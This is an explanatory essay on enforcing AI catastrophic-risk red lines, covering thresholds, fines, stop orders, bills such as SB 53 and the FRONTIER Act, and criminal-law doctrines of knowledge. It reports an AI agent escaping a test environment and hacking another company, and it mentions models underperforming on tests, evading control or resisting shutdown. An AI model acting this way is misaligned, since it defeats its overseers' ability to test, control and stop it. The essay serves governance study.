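# Accountability for knowingly crossing AI catastrophic-risk red lines: liability, stop orders and proportionality

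## Red lines and the legal tools for enforcing them

In AI governance, a red line is a limit, stated in advance, on what an AI system may do, be able to do, or put at risk. Governments, companies and campaigners have drawn red lines around, for example, help with biological weapons and systems that can break into computer networks without human direction. Some of these lines are law, many more are company policy, and some exist only in bills or campaign texts. The legal options when a developer or state knowingly crosses a line depend first on which kind it is.

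*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of red lines to arms control. The bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines treat certain risks as intolerable, whereas ordinary safety regulation tries to manage risks. Some writers on AI keep that strict sense. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, treats red lines as non-negotiable prohibitions. Others use the term more loosely. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a red line is a threshold at which developers or governments respond on a large scale, though not necessarily with a ban.

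### Triggers and prohibitions

A threshold is the measurable point at which a red line or a safety duty begins to apply. A trigger threshold requires safeguards or reports once a model reaches it, but does not forbid going further. A prohibition threshold forbids going further, either entirely or without permission.

OpenAI crossed a trigger threshold in the summer of 2026. Its safety framework is a published document that sets risk thresholds and states what the company will do when a model reaches them. One threshold, "Critical" cyber capability, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached this level. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did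 not yet meet stricter security controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published eleven days later, describes a two-week halt to one kind of training on its latest models, with the largest planned training run still on hold. On September 3, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Reaching the threshold had delayed the company's work and cost it money, but the framework allowed the release of such a model with sufficient safeguards.

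The clearest recent example of a prohibition threshold is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Congress has not passed it. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down.

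A trigger threshold, which requires safeguards once a model reaches it, can become a prohibition. Meta's framework, excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, commits the company to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. The distinction matters for accountability because it determines what counts as a breach. A developer breaches a prohibition by crossing the threshold, but breaches a trigger only if it continues without the required safeguards.

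### Who draws the lines

Most company red lines stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. According to the UK government, which co-hosted the summit with South Korea, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published safety policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

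These promises are voluntary, and a company can rewrite them. Anthropic's earlier policy contained a commitment to pause development (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version, which it describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Many commitments are also too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company has kept them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve company frameworks.

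Legislatures can give red lines legal force. California now requires large frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general AI models) to publish a framework and comply with it, so a developer that breaks its own published rule can also break the law. The European Union's AI Act goes further and bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities. Campaigners want an agreement between governments, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines has asked governments to reach one by the end of 2026.

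*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of jurisdictions outside the leading AI powers, found that their prohibitions mostly concern how people use general-purpose AI. The international debate on red lines, however, is largely about what a model can do. A ban on use binds the person who misuses a model but may not bind the developer who built and released it.

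### An invented case

Suppose a developer has published a safety framework with a threshold for bioweapons assistance. A model reaches the threshold when it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. (OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk is similar.) The framework rules out release until the developer has filters that block dangerous answers and security strong enough to keep thieves from copying the model.

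The developer's tests show that its new model has reached the threshold. Neither safeguard is finished. The testing team reports both facts to the managers in writing. The managers release the model anyway, and nobody is harmed in the first few weeks.

In this release case, reaching the threshold triggers the requirement for safeguards, and the breach is the release without them. Real disputes will rarely be this clear, but we can use the case to examine whether and when each legal tool would apply to these managers.

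### The tools

| Tool | Who acts | When | What they must prove | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Injured people or their families, in a civil court | After harm | The harm, its link to the defendant's conduct and usually carelessness; under strict liability, no carelessness | The defendant pays the victims |
| Civil penalty | A regulator or attorney general | After the crossing, with or without harm | That the defendant broke a legal duty | A fine without a criminal conviction, often for each day of the breach |
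| Criminal punishment | A prosecutor | After the crossing or after harm, depending on the offence | The forbidden act and usually a guilty state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | Fines, and prison for individuals |
| Injunction | An attorney general or affected party asks; a judge decides | Before a threatened crossing, or afterwards to stop it continuing | An actual or threatened legal wrong, and ordinarily harm that money could not repair | A court order to do something or to stop |
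| Emergency order | A minister or agency | Before harm, and sometimes before the crossing | That the danger is grave and close; fuller proof can follow at review | Immediate suspension or restriction of the model |
| Licence | An agency | Before the activity begins | The developer must prove that it meets the conditions | Permission, refusal or later withdrawal |
| Measures between states | Other states, alone or together | After a state breaks an obligation | That the obligation bound the state and that the state broke it | Demands to stop, claims for reparation, countermeasures |

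Countermeasures, in the last row, are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state meet its obligations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that Congress has not passed, combines several of these tools. It would require large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which roughly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. Defying the order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance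 could lead to up to ten years in prison.

The only criminal penalty in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) is for wilfully violating an emergency order. The managers in the release case would expose their company to daily fines from release, but they would risk prison only if the Secretary then ordered the model withdrawn and they refused. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would come closer to punishing the release itself. According to Crowell & Moring, it would impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards.

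Other bills would give different bodies the power to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, now in a House committee, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which went to a Senate committee in September 2025, would work more like a licence, barring developers from deploying a covered model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. All these bills will lapse in January 2027 unless the present Congress passes them.

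Courts can issue injunctions without a new statute, and California has already asked for one. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants the judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them. The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

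### Answering for harm and answering for the crossing

AI law can attach consequences to crossing a red line or to the harm that results. Traffic law does both. A driver who runs a red light owes a fine even if the junction is empty, and also owes compensation if they hit someone. In the release case, the managers would face consequences in those first weeks, before any harm appears, only if the law covers the crossing itself.

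A developer owes damages only once someone has been harmed. If a customer later used the model to make a pathogen, the victims would have to link their injuries to the model's help and, in an ordinary negligence suit, show that the developer fell below the standard of care. Judges and juries would define that standard during the litigation, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. A penalty for crossing the red line requires proof only of the published threshold, the test result, the missing safeguards and the date of release.

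For everyday injuries, waiting for harm before imposing liability is tolerable because the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful in advance. That stops working when the damage exceeds what the company owns. A defendant without enough assets to compensate its victims in full is judgment-proof, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental liability that the problem is real. Suppose the developer is worth $50 billion and the early release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can pay at most $50 billion, so its expected liability is only $50 million. If three months' head start on a competitor is worth $200 million, the release makes financial sense for the company even though the expected harm is five times that gain. A fine of $1 million a day over those three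 months would add about $90 million, which still leaves the company ahead. An order to withdraw the model would take away the head start.

The harm might also disable the people and institutions that would respond to it. Dead victims cannot sue, though their families can if they survive. A court cannot enforce a judgment if the disaster has closed it, or if the company has collapsed along with much of the economy. These problems defeat penalties that are imposed only after the catastrophe. A fine for releasing a model without its safeguards falls due while the company, the court and the public are all still there. The post on the OECD's site therefore seems too broad when it concludes from these problems that liability, fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviours that lead to an irreversible loss of human control.

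Damages are still useful because nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that some harms will emerge only once people use a system, whatever rules the developer has followed. If no red line covers a harm, no one can be punished for crossing one, but victims will still need compensation.

Crossing-based rules also apply to conduct that would have turned out harmless, and can do so because the line was badly placed. The AI researchers in the interview study were divided on red lines for reasons like this. Some feared that a line drawn too early would hold back useful work, and one doubted that anyone could verify compliance. A former researcher at a leading lab called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule is enough in the release case, since the threshold was public and the developer's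 own tests showed that the model had reached it.

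## What makes a threshold precise enough to enforce

The release case was simple because nobody disputed the test result, but a developer facing daily fines would. The threshold in that case is "meaningful help" for someone with basic technical training, and the developer's lawyers could argue that the help was slight or that a search engine would have given as much. A penalty or stop order is far more likely to withstand such arguments if the threshold was precise from the start.

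### Four kinds of line

An outcome line refers to harm, such as 50 deaths. A capability line refers to what tests show a model can do. An estimated-risk line sets a maximum for the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A conduct line refers to something the developer does or fails to do, such as skipping a required test or disobeying an order.

| Line on | Clarity | Measurable before harm? | Resistance to gaming | Closeness to the real danger |
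|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Good, though people may dispute the cause | No | High, since mass harm is hard to hide | It is the danger itself |
| Capability | Good if the rule names the test | Yes | Medium: a developer can test weakly, and a model may underperform | Medium: a model's ability does not show how people will use it |
| Estimated risk | A clear number from disputable inputs | Only as an estimate | Low: small changes in the assumptions move the result | High if the estimate is sound |
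| Conduct | Very good | Yes | Medium: paperwork may satisfy the rule | Low |

The main conflict is between how clear a threshold is and how closely it tracks the danger. People want a red line to prevent deaths and damage, but by the time anyone can count them, the line has failed. Capability tests produce results in time, but, as Jackson and colleagues stress, proving that a capability exists does not show how likely people are to use it for harm or how bad the harm would be.

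Violations are easiest to prove when a threshold is defined by conduct. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, requires a company to report a safety incident within fifteen days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. A regulator can check compliance by comparing the time of discovery with the time of the report. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) criticizes such rules for requiring companies to describe what they are doing but not to prove that it works. A developer could file every report on time and still release a dangerous model.

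The release case combines a capability line (the test result) with a conduct line (the release without safeguards). This is probably the best arrangement for enforcement, because the only technical question is whether the model reached the threshold. The other questions, such as which safeguards were running and who approved the release, are the kind courts decide routinely.

### Catastrophic risk, clause by clause

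American lawmakers have mostly defined catastrophic AI risk by its outcomes. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, contains almost the same definition.

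In law, "foreseeable" usually refers to what a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated, so a company could not escape the definition by never looking into the danger. "Material" is harder to interpret because it must exclude trivial risks, but neither text attaches a probability to it. In American securities law, courts decide whether a possible event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude, an approach the Supreme Court adopted in Basic v. Levinson (1988). A judge who borrowed that approach might well find a 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic material, though one who took the word to mean "substantial" might not.

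The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, a looser test than being its only cause. The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model. Developers would probably rely on this exclusion in bioweapons cases, because much of the relevant biology is published. A court would then have to decide whether a model that gathers scattered facts into a working plan has supplied anything new.

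Only certain kinds of incident count. A California State Assembly analysis lists those in SB 53:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

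A hacker who directs a model throughout an attack on a power grid seems to fall outside this list, because a human is in charge. The FRONTIER Act would narrow that gap by adding cyber weapons to the first item. It would also replace "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available", which a tester could at least check against search results.

The bill does not define a "single incident", so malware that spreads through a thousand companies over two months could count as one incident or a thousand. Property includes intangible property but not the value of shares, so a fall in stock prices after an attack would not count towards the $1 billion threshold.

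The weakest definition is that of "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill would require for an emergency order. The bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", where the adjectives describe the risk rather than the harm. A risk is arguably present as soon as a dangerous model exists, even if an attack would take years to prepare, and on that reading "imminent" adds almost nothing. On a narrower reading, the disaster itself must be close, but the bill doesn't specify how many hours or days away it can be.

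### Two models with similar expected harm

The $1 billion cut-off gives odd results even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose model A has a 1-in-100 chance of causing $50 billion of property damage in one incident, and model B has a 1-in-2 chance of causing $900 million. The expected harm (probability times damage) is $500 million for A and $450 million for B.

Model B is fifty times as likely as Model A to cause its disaster, but it cannot meet the damage test because $900 million in damage is below the cut-off. Model A can meet the test only if a 1-in-100 chance is "material". If a court decided it was not, neither model would pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

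The FRONTIER Act's second standard takes probability into account. Licensed verification bodies would assess whether the largest developers had reduced risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. The cut-off distorts this standard too. A's $500 million would count in this weighing if its risk were material, but B's $450 million would not, because B is below the cut-off and so poses no catastrophic risk under the Act. The permitted risk would also rise with the benefits, so two equally dangerous models could receive different verdicts.

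The rationale for a high cut-off is that it reserves special rules for harms too large for a defendant to pay for. A large developer could pay for model B's $900 million in harm, but few could pay for model A's $50 billion. However, the amount a developer can pay depends on its assets, and the cut-off is the same for a developer worth $2 billion as for one worth $500 billion.

Critics disagree about whether the definition is too narrow. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the 50-person or $1 billion standard is too high for employees who want to report a danger, and calls it "difficult to prove, arbitrary and ambiguous". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the definition as relatively broad. Both have a point, since the definition covers several kinds of danger but only the largest disasters. *More on SB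 53*, a newsletter post written before the law passed, complains that the bill mischaracterises risk. It also objects to reserving the law's main duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, arguing that being trained by a small company doesn't make a model safer.

The definition matters less in California than this dispute might suggest, because the developer writes the thresholds that the state can enforce. Its framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify catastrophic risks, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A vague threshold therefore exposes a company to less risk of enforcement than a precise one. The FRONTIER Act would also start from the developer's own thresholds, but it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, which could force companies to be more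 precise.

### From company wording to a common test

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and tried to derive a shared minimum from them. OpenAI defined its "High" threshold for cyberattacks by what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind defined its threshold by a result, "additional expected harm at severe scale", so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had dropped its cyber category in February 2026.

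Two models released in April 2026 attempted TLO, a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all of it in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI applied the safeguards attached to its High threshold. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts but crossed no cyber threshold, because Anthropic's policy did not contain one. A company can take precautions that its policy does not require, but nobody can hold the company to them.

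The July 2026 method for a shared minimum has four steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method. One example is a criminal group that uses ransomware against a small business.
2. Estimate the baseline harm, meaning the yearly harm without AI. For each scenario, this is the number of attempts (*N*) times the chance that an attempt succeeds (*P*) times the damage from each success (*h*). For cybercrime as a whole, Anterola and colleagues start from $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.
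3. Estimate the same product with AI and subtract the baseline. The added harm is (*N* × *P* × *h* with AI) − (*N* × *P* × *h* without AI), summed over the scenarios. Then adjust for the form of release, since a model open to everyone creates more exposure than one restricted to vetted customers.
4. Find an indicator, such as a benchmark score, that tracks these quantities. It should be hard enough that leading models do not already score near the maximum, other groups should be able to confirm the results, and it should bear directly on the risk. For cyberattacks, TLO came closest.

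A model as capable as Mythos Preview and open to the public would add about $68 billion of harm a year, according to the calculation. About $50 billion of this would come from high-volume crime such as phishing, and the other $18 billion from more skilled attackers. Many of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, and the total excludes the help AI gives defenders. But even without any of the high-volume crime, the result is far above $1 billion.

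But the $68 billion is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires $1 billion in damage from one incident, so a model could add tens of billions of dollars of harm every year through small crimes without posing a catastrophic risk under California law.

Anterola and colleagues base their lowest threshold on a test result and do not ask anyone to enforce the dollar figure. A model needs stronger safeguards once its rate of complete TLO attacks is distinguishable from zero. Before testing, the tester must fix the software, the number of attempts and a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Models succeed more often when they can process more text, so without a fixed budget a developer could stay under the threshold by testing with fewer tokens.

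The proposed margin of error makes no difference, though. The threshold applies when the lower end of a confidence interval, the range of success rates compatible with the results, is above zero. Under the statistical method the paper specifies, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky attempt would be enough. A model can also stay below the threshold through bad luck, since one with a true success rate of 20% has an 11% chance of failing ten attempts in a row.

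GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both passed this lowest threshold before the paper appeared, so the open question concerns the higher thresholds it sketches, for finding unknown software flaws and for breaking into well-defended systems unaided. The companies' wording has little in common at these levels. OpenAI's Critical threshold, which Astra reached in September, had no equivalent in the Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks that the paper compared. Nobody can enforce a shared minimum either. Outsiders can run the test now, but no public body can compel the necessary audits, and California penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a common standard.

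### Where the numbers run out

The method did not work for biological weapons, the subject of the release case. Researchers can use incident reports to correct a bad estimate of cybercrime, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often they succeed. Success also depends on physical stages and hands-on skill, while most tests measure knowledge. Leading models score near the maximum on questions about planning, but these scores are weak evidence of whether a novice could carry out the remaining stages.

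Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to measuring the whole process. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that the company had set in advance. The sample was small and Anthropic reported no confidence interval, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may be noise, which makes it a poor basis for a fine.

Anthropic has also found its own wording hard to apply. One of its thresholds covers "significant help" to capable groups working on weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company acknowledged that many models already give such help if the phrase is read literally. It did not treat the threshold as crossed, because it thought the literal reading did not match the risks the policy was about. The company may well be right about the risk, but a regulator enforcing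 the published text could argue for the literal reading, and no measurement would settle that dispute over wording.

Jackson and colleagues (September 2026) describe existing company thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability. They single out "meaningful uplift", a phrase much like the "meaningful help" in the release case, as too imprecise to enforce consistently. They propose better quantitative modelling, but the 22 experts at their workshop gave reasons to doubt that risk estimates could serve as the enforceable line any time soon. A risk model covers only the scenarios its builders thought to include, so many current models may give a lower bound on the danger, whereas a safety threshold needs an estimate closer to the worst case. Nobody can check the estimates against past AI catastrophes either, because there have been none.

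Risk estimates are therefore more useful for choosing a threshold than for proving that someone crossed it. Officials can use a rough calculation to decide that a certain TLO result calls for safeguards, and revise the rule when they have better data, but a court deciding on a fine needs a measurement that a second laboratory could repeat.

### A line for automated AI research

Choosing between a clear threshold and a relevant one is hardest for AI systems that do AI research. People fear a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the creation of better AI, and no single attack or injury would mark its start. Anterola and colleagues propose setting the threshold at AI progress at least five times faster than its past trend for at least three months.

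OpenAI's threshold referred to a fivefold speed-up lasting several months, and Anthropic's to a doubled rate of progress, measured over a year. Both can represent the same gain. Three months at five times the normal pace produce 15 months of progress, and a year at double pace produces 24, so each gains 12 months over the normal pace.

To apply the threshold, they divide the rise in a company's score on a combined benchmark index by the time between models. Anthropic's score rose by 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, a rate of about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so the ratio is 2.7, well short of five. But the same pace would exceed Anthropic's doubling if it lasted a year, so the choice of period can decide the result. A company could also lower its measured rate by delaying a release, and Anthropic chose the benchmarks used to score Mythos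 Preview. The ratio also doesn't distinguish acceleration caused by AI from acceleration caused by buying more computers.

Many researchers doubt that any such line would work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), the study mentioned earlier, is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Eleven participants worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were in academia, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Because the sample was small and not random, the study is a better guide to the arguments than to how many people hold each view.

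The participants were divided over red lines. Those in favour could point out that 20 of the 25 considered automated research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and that researchers in 17 interviews feared development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. A fixed rule is also hard for companies to reinterpret quietly during a race.

The objections were more detailed, and even supporters shared some of them. One forecaster said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the feared explosion in capabilities. Besides the doubts about verification and premature lines, some participants thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance, and one warned that a line drawn too late is useless. Almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research, and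 five clearly preferred these to rigid thresholds.

Reporting duties also need precise thresholds, because a company has to know when it must report. But a badly placed trigger threshold only wastes some staff time, while a badly placed prohibition could halt valuable research. Given the current state of measurement, trigger thresholds are easier to defend than prohibitions for automated research. They would have to cover internal use as well as release, because 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such systems to themselves, and a rule that applied only on release would miss them.

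### What a court or agency would need

An enforceable threshold needs a named test, a margin of error, a named assessor and a date. Naming the test means fixing everything that could change the score, including the test's version, the computing budget, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts. It also means planning to replace the test, because models improve until an old test no longer distinguishes between them.

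How an agency treats the margin of error should depend on the legal consequence of the result. Suppose the threshold is a 5% success rate on TLO. Before imposing a fine for crossing it, an agency could require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 5%. Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts would meet that standard, with a lower end of about 26%, while GPT-5.5's 2 in 10 would not, with a lower end of about 3%. For a duty to add safeguards, the agency could instead require the developer to show that the upper end is below 5%. Ten failures in ten attempts would leave the upper end at 31%, and the developer would need 72 failures in a row to bring it below 5%.

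The rule must also specify whose result counts. The UK's AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview had completed TLO in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later evaluation found 6 of 10. If a public institute and a developer can produce different scores, each side will bring its own to court. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit by an outside body with no financial interest in the developer, but the audit would check whether the developer had complied with its own framework, including whatever test it had chosen.

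Dates establish which version of a framework applied and when the duty began. For OpenAI's Astra, a duty triggered by reasonable doubt would have begun on August 7, which was 27 days before a duty triggered by confirmation. A testing deadline is just as important, because without one a developer can avoid officially crossing the threshold by never running the test.

For the release case, a better rule might require a named public institute to run a specified trial within 30 days of the end of training, comparing novices who use the model with novices who have only the internet. The developer could release the model without its filters and security in place only if the trial showed, with 95% confidence, that the model less than doubled the novices' scores. If the managers released it without those safeguards before the result arrived, the release would be a breach regardless of the result.

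## What it means to cross a threshold knowingly

In the release case, the managers had the test result in writing and released the model anyway. If they had instead left the report unread, or told the testing team to stop sending results, the model would have been just as dangerous and a flat fine might have been the same. But the most serious punishments would have been harder to impose, because prison usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind, as do most awards of punitive damages. Knowledge also matters in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company knowingly tested models without the necessary safeguards.

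### Degrees of fault

American lawyers usually grade fault using section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, drafted the Code in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes. Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* describes its four mental states as dominant in American criminal law. The Code also allows minor offences that require no fault.

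| Degree of fault | What it means | The release case with one fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants to do the act or bring about the result | The managers release the model because they want a terrorist group to use it |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of the relevant facts, and practically certain of any result the offence includes | Nothing changes: the managers have read the report |
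| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The report gives a 30% chance that the model has reached the threshold |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | The report sits unread in the managers' inboxes |
| No fault | The person's state of mind is irrelevant | Careful tests put the model below the threshold, and a year later a new technique shows that it was above |

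Recklessness and criminal negligence both require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. If a criminal statute doesn't mention a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. The managers with the unread report would therefore commit no crime unless the legislature had expressly made negligence enough.

The Code applies these tests to each part of an offence separately. The managers in the release case knew that they were releasing the model, that it had reached the threshold and that the safeguards were unfinished. If the offence also required deaths, they would meet the knowledge test for that part only if they were practically certain that the release would kill someone. A manager who sees a 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic is not practically certain of one, so the same person can knowingly cross the threshold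 and be at most reckless about the deaths. Because hardly any developer will be practically certain of causing a catastrophe, a legislature that wants to punish knowing conduct should define the offence by the crossing.

Under the Code, the managers would not need to know that the release was illegal. When a statute punishes "wilful" conduct, federal courts sometimes require more, such as an intention to disobey the law. Prosecutors could prove that intention most easily if the managers had defied an order addressed to them.

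### Choosing not to know

Managers might avoid looking at evidence so that they can't be said to know what it shows. Courts call this wilful blindness, and the leading American case is *Global-Tech v. SEB*. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and sold its version to Sunbeam for the American market. It asked a lawyer to check for patents but didn't mention that it had copied SEB's design. The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) held that a jury could treat Pentalpha as knowing that it was encouraging infringement.

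The Court required that the defendant both believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk, which the justices rejected as too close to recklessness. The law firm Miller & Chevalier considers the distinction from recklessness important because many earlier versions of the test seemed to cover people who had recklessly ignored a fact.

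*Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but the Court took its test from criminal law. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, objected that the Court had never before accepted wilful blindness in place of the knowledge a statute required. The Heritage Foundation's *The Supreme Court's Willful Blindness Doctrine* makes the same objection and warns of wrongful convictions, since lower courts had already misused the doctrine.

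The *Model Penal Code* requires prosecutors to prove less. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist. A manager who is 90% sure that the model has reached the threshold, and never asks, would therefore count as knowing. Under *Global-Tech*, a prosecutor would also need to show a deliberate step, such as an instruction to keep test results out of email. An AI developer could also copy Pentalpha's approach by hiring an outside evaluator and withholding the version of the model most likely to fail.

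### What a company knows

Courts ordinarily treat a company as knowing whatever its employees learn in the course of their jobs. In the release case, the developer would therefore know about the crossing as soon as the testing team did, even if no manager opened the report.

A federal appeals court went further in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by presenting several cheques at once. The bank filed no reports, and a jury convicted it on 31 counts. The trial judge had told jurors to add up what different employees knew, so that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a second knew another, the bank knew both.

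The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communications. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among departments and should not escape liability by doing so. But the jury also had to find that the bank had acted wilfully, through either a particular employee or "flagrant organizational indifference" to the rules. A former teller testified that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once skipped a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The conviction may therefore not have depended on combining what different employees knew. Another federal appeals court rejected collective knowledge as proof in a 2010 fraud case against the contractor SAIC.

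The dispute would matter if an AI developer's biology team knew that the model had reached the threshold and its engineers knew that the filters were unfinished, but the manager approving the release knew neither fact. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. Combining what the two teams knew seems fair here because the safety framework required the developer to bring those facts together before release. It is harder to justify if nobody had reason to connect them.

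The responsible corporate officer rule allows executives to be punished for violations they did not know about. Savage and McCrary (2012), in *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech*, describe it as a way for prosecutors to seek jail time without proving that the defendant knew of any wrongdoing. The rule comes from food and drug law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to. The fine was $250. Executives can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

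The chief executive of an AI company usually has the power to stop a release. But the rule applies only if there is an underlying criminal offence, and California's SB 53 contains only civil penalties.

### Knowing endangerment

American waste law already contains a serious crime that requires knowledge and danger but no injury. It appears in the U.S. Code's *Federal enforcement* provisions on hazardous waste, at 42 U.S.C. 6928(e), and is called knowing endangerment. The prosecution must prove that:

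1. the defendant transported, treated, stored, disposed of or exported hazardous waste or certain used oil;
2. this broke one of several listed rules, such as the ban on storing waste without a permit;
3. the defendant acted knowingly; and
4. the defendant knew at the time that this placed another person in imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury.

An individual convicted of endangering someone's life faces up to fifteen years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. Without the endangerment, the underlying offences carry at most two or five years for a first conviction. An organisation convicted of endangerment faces a fine of up to $1 million, which is small for a large company. Fines for the underlying offences can reach $50,000 a day, so they could exceed that maximum after three weeks.

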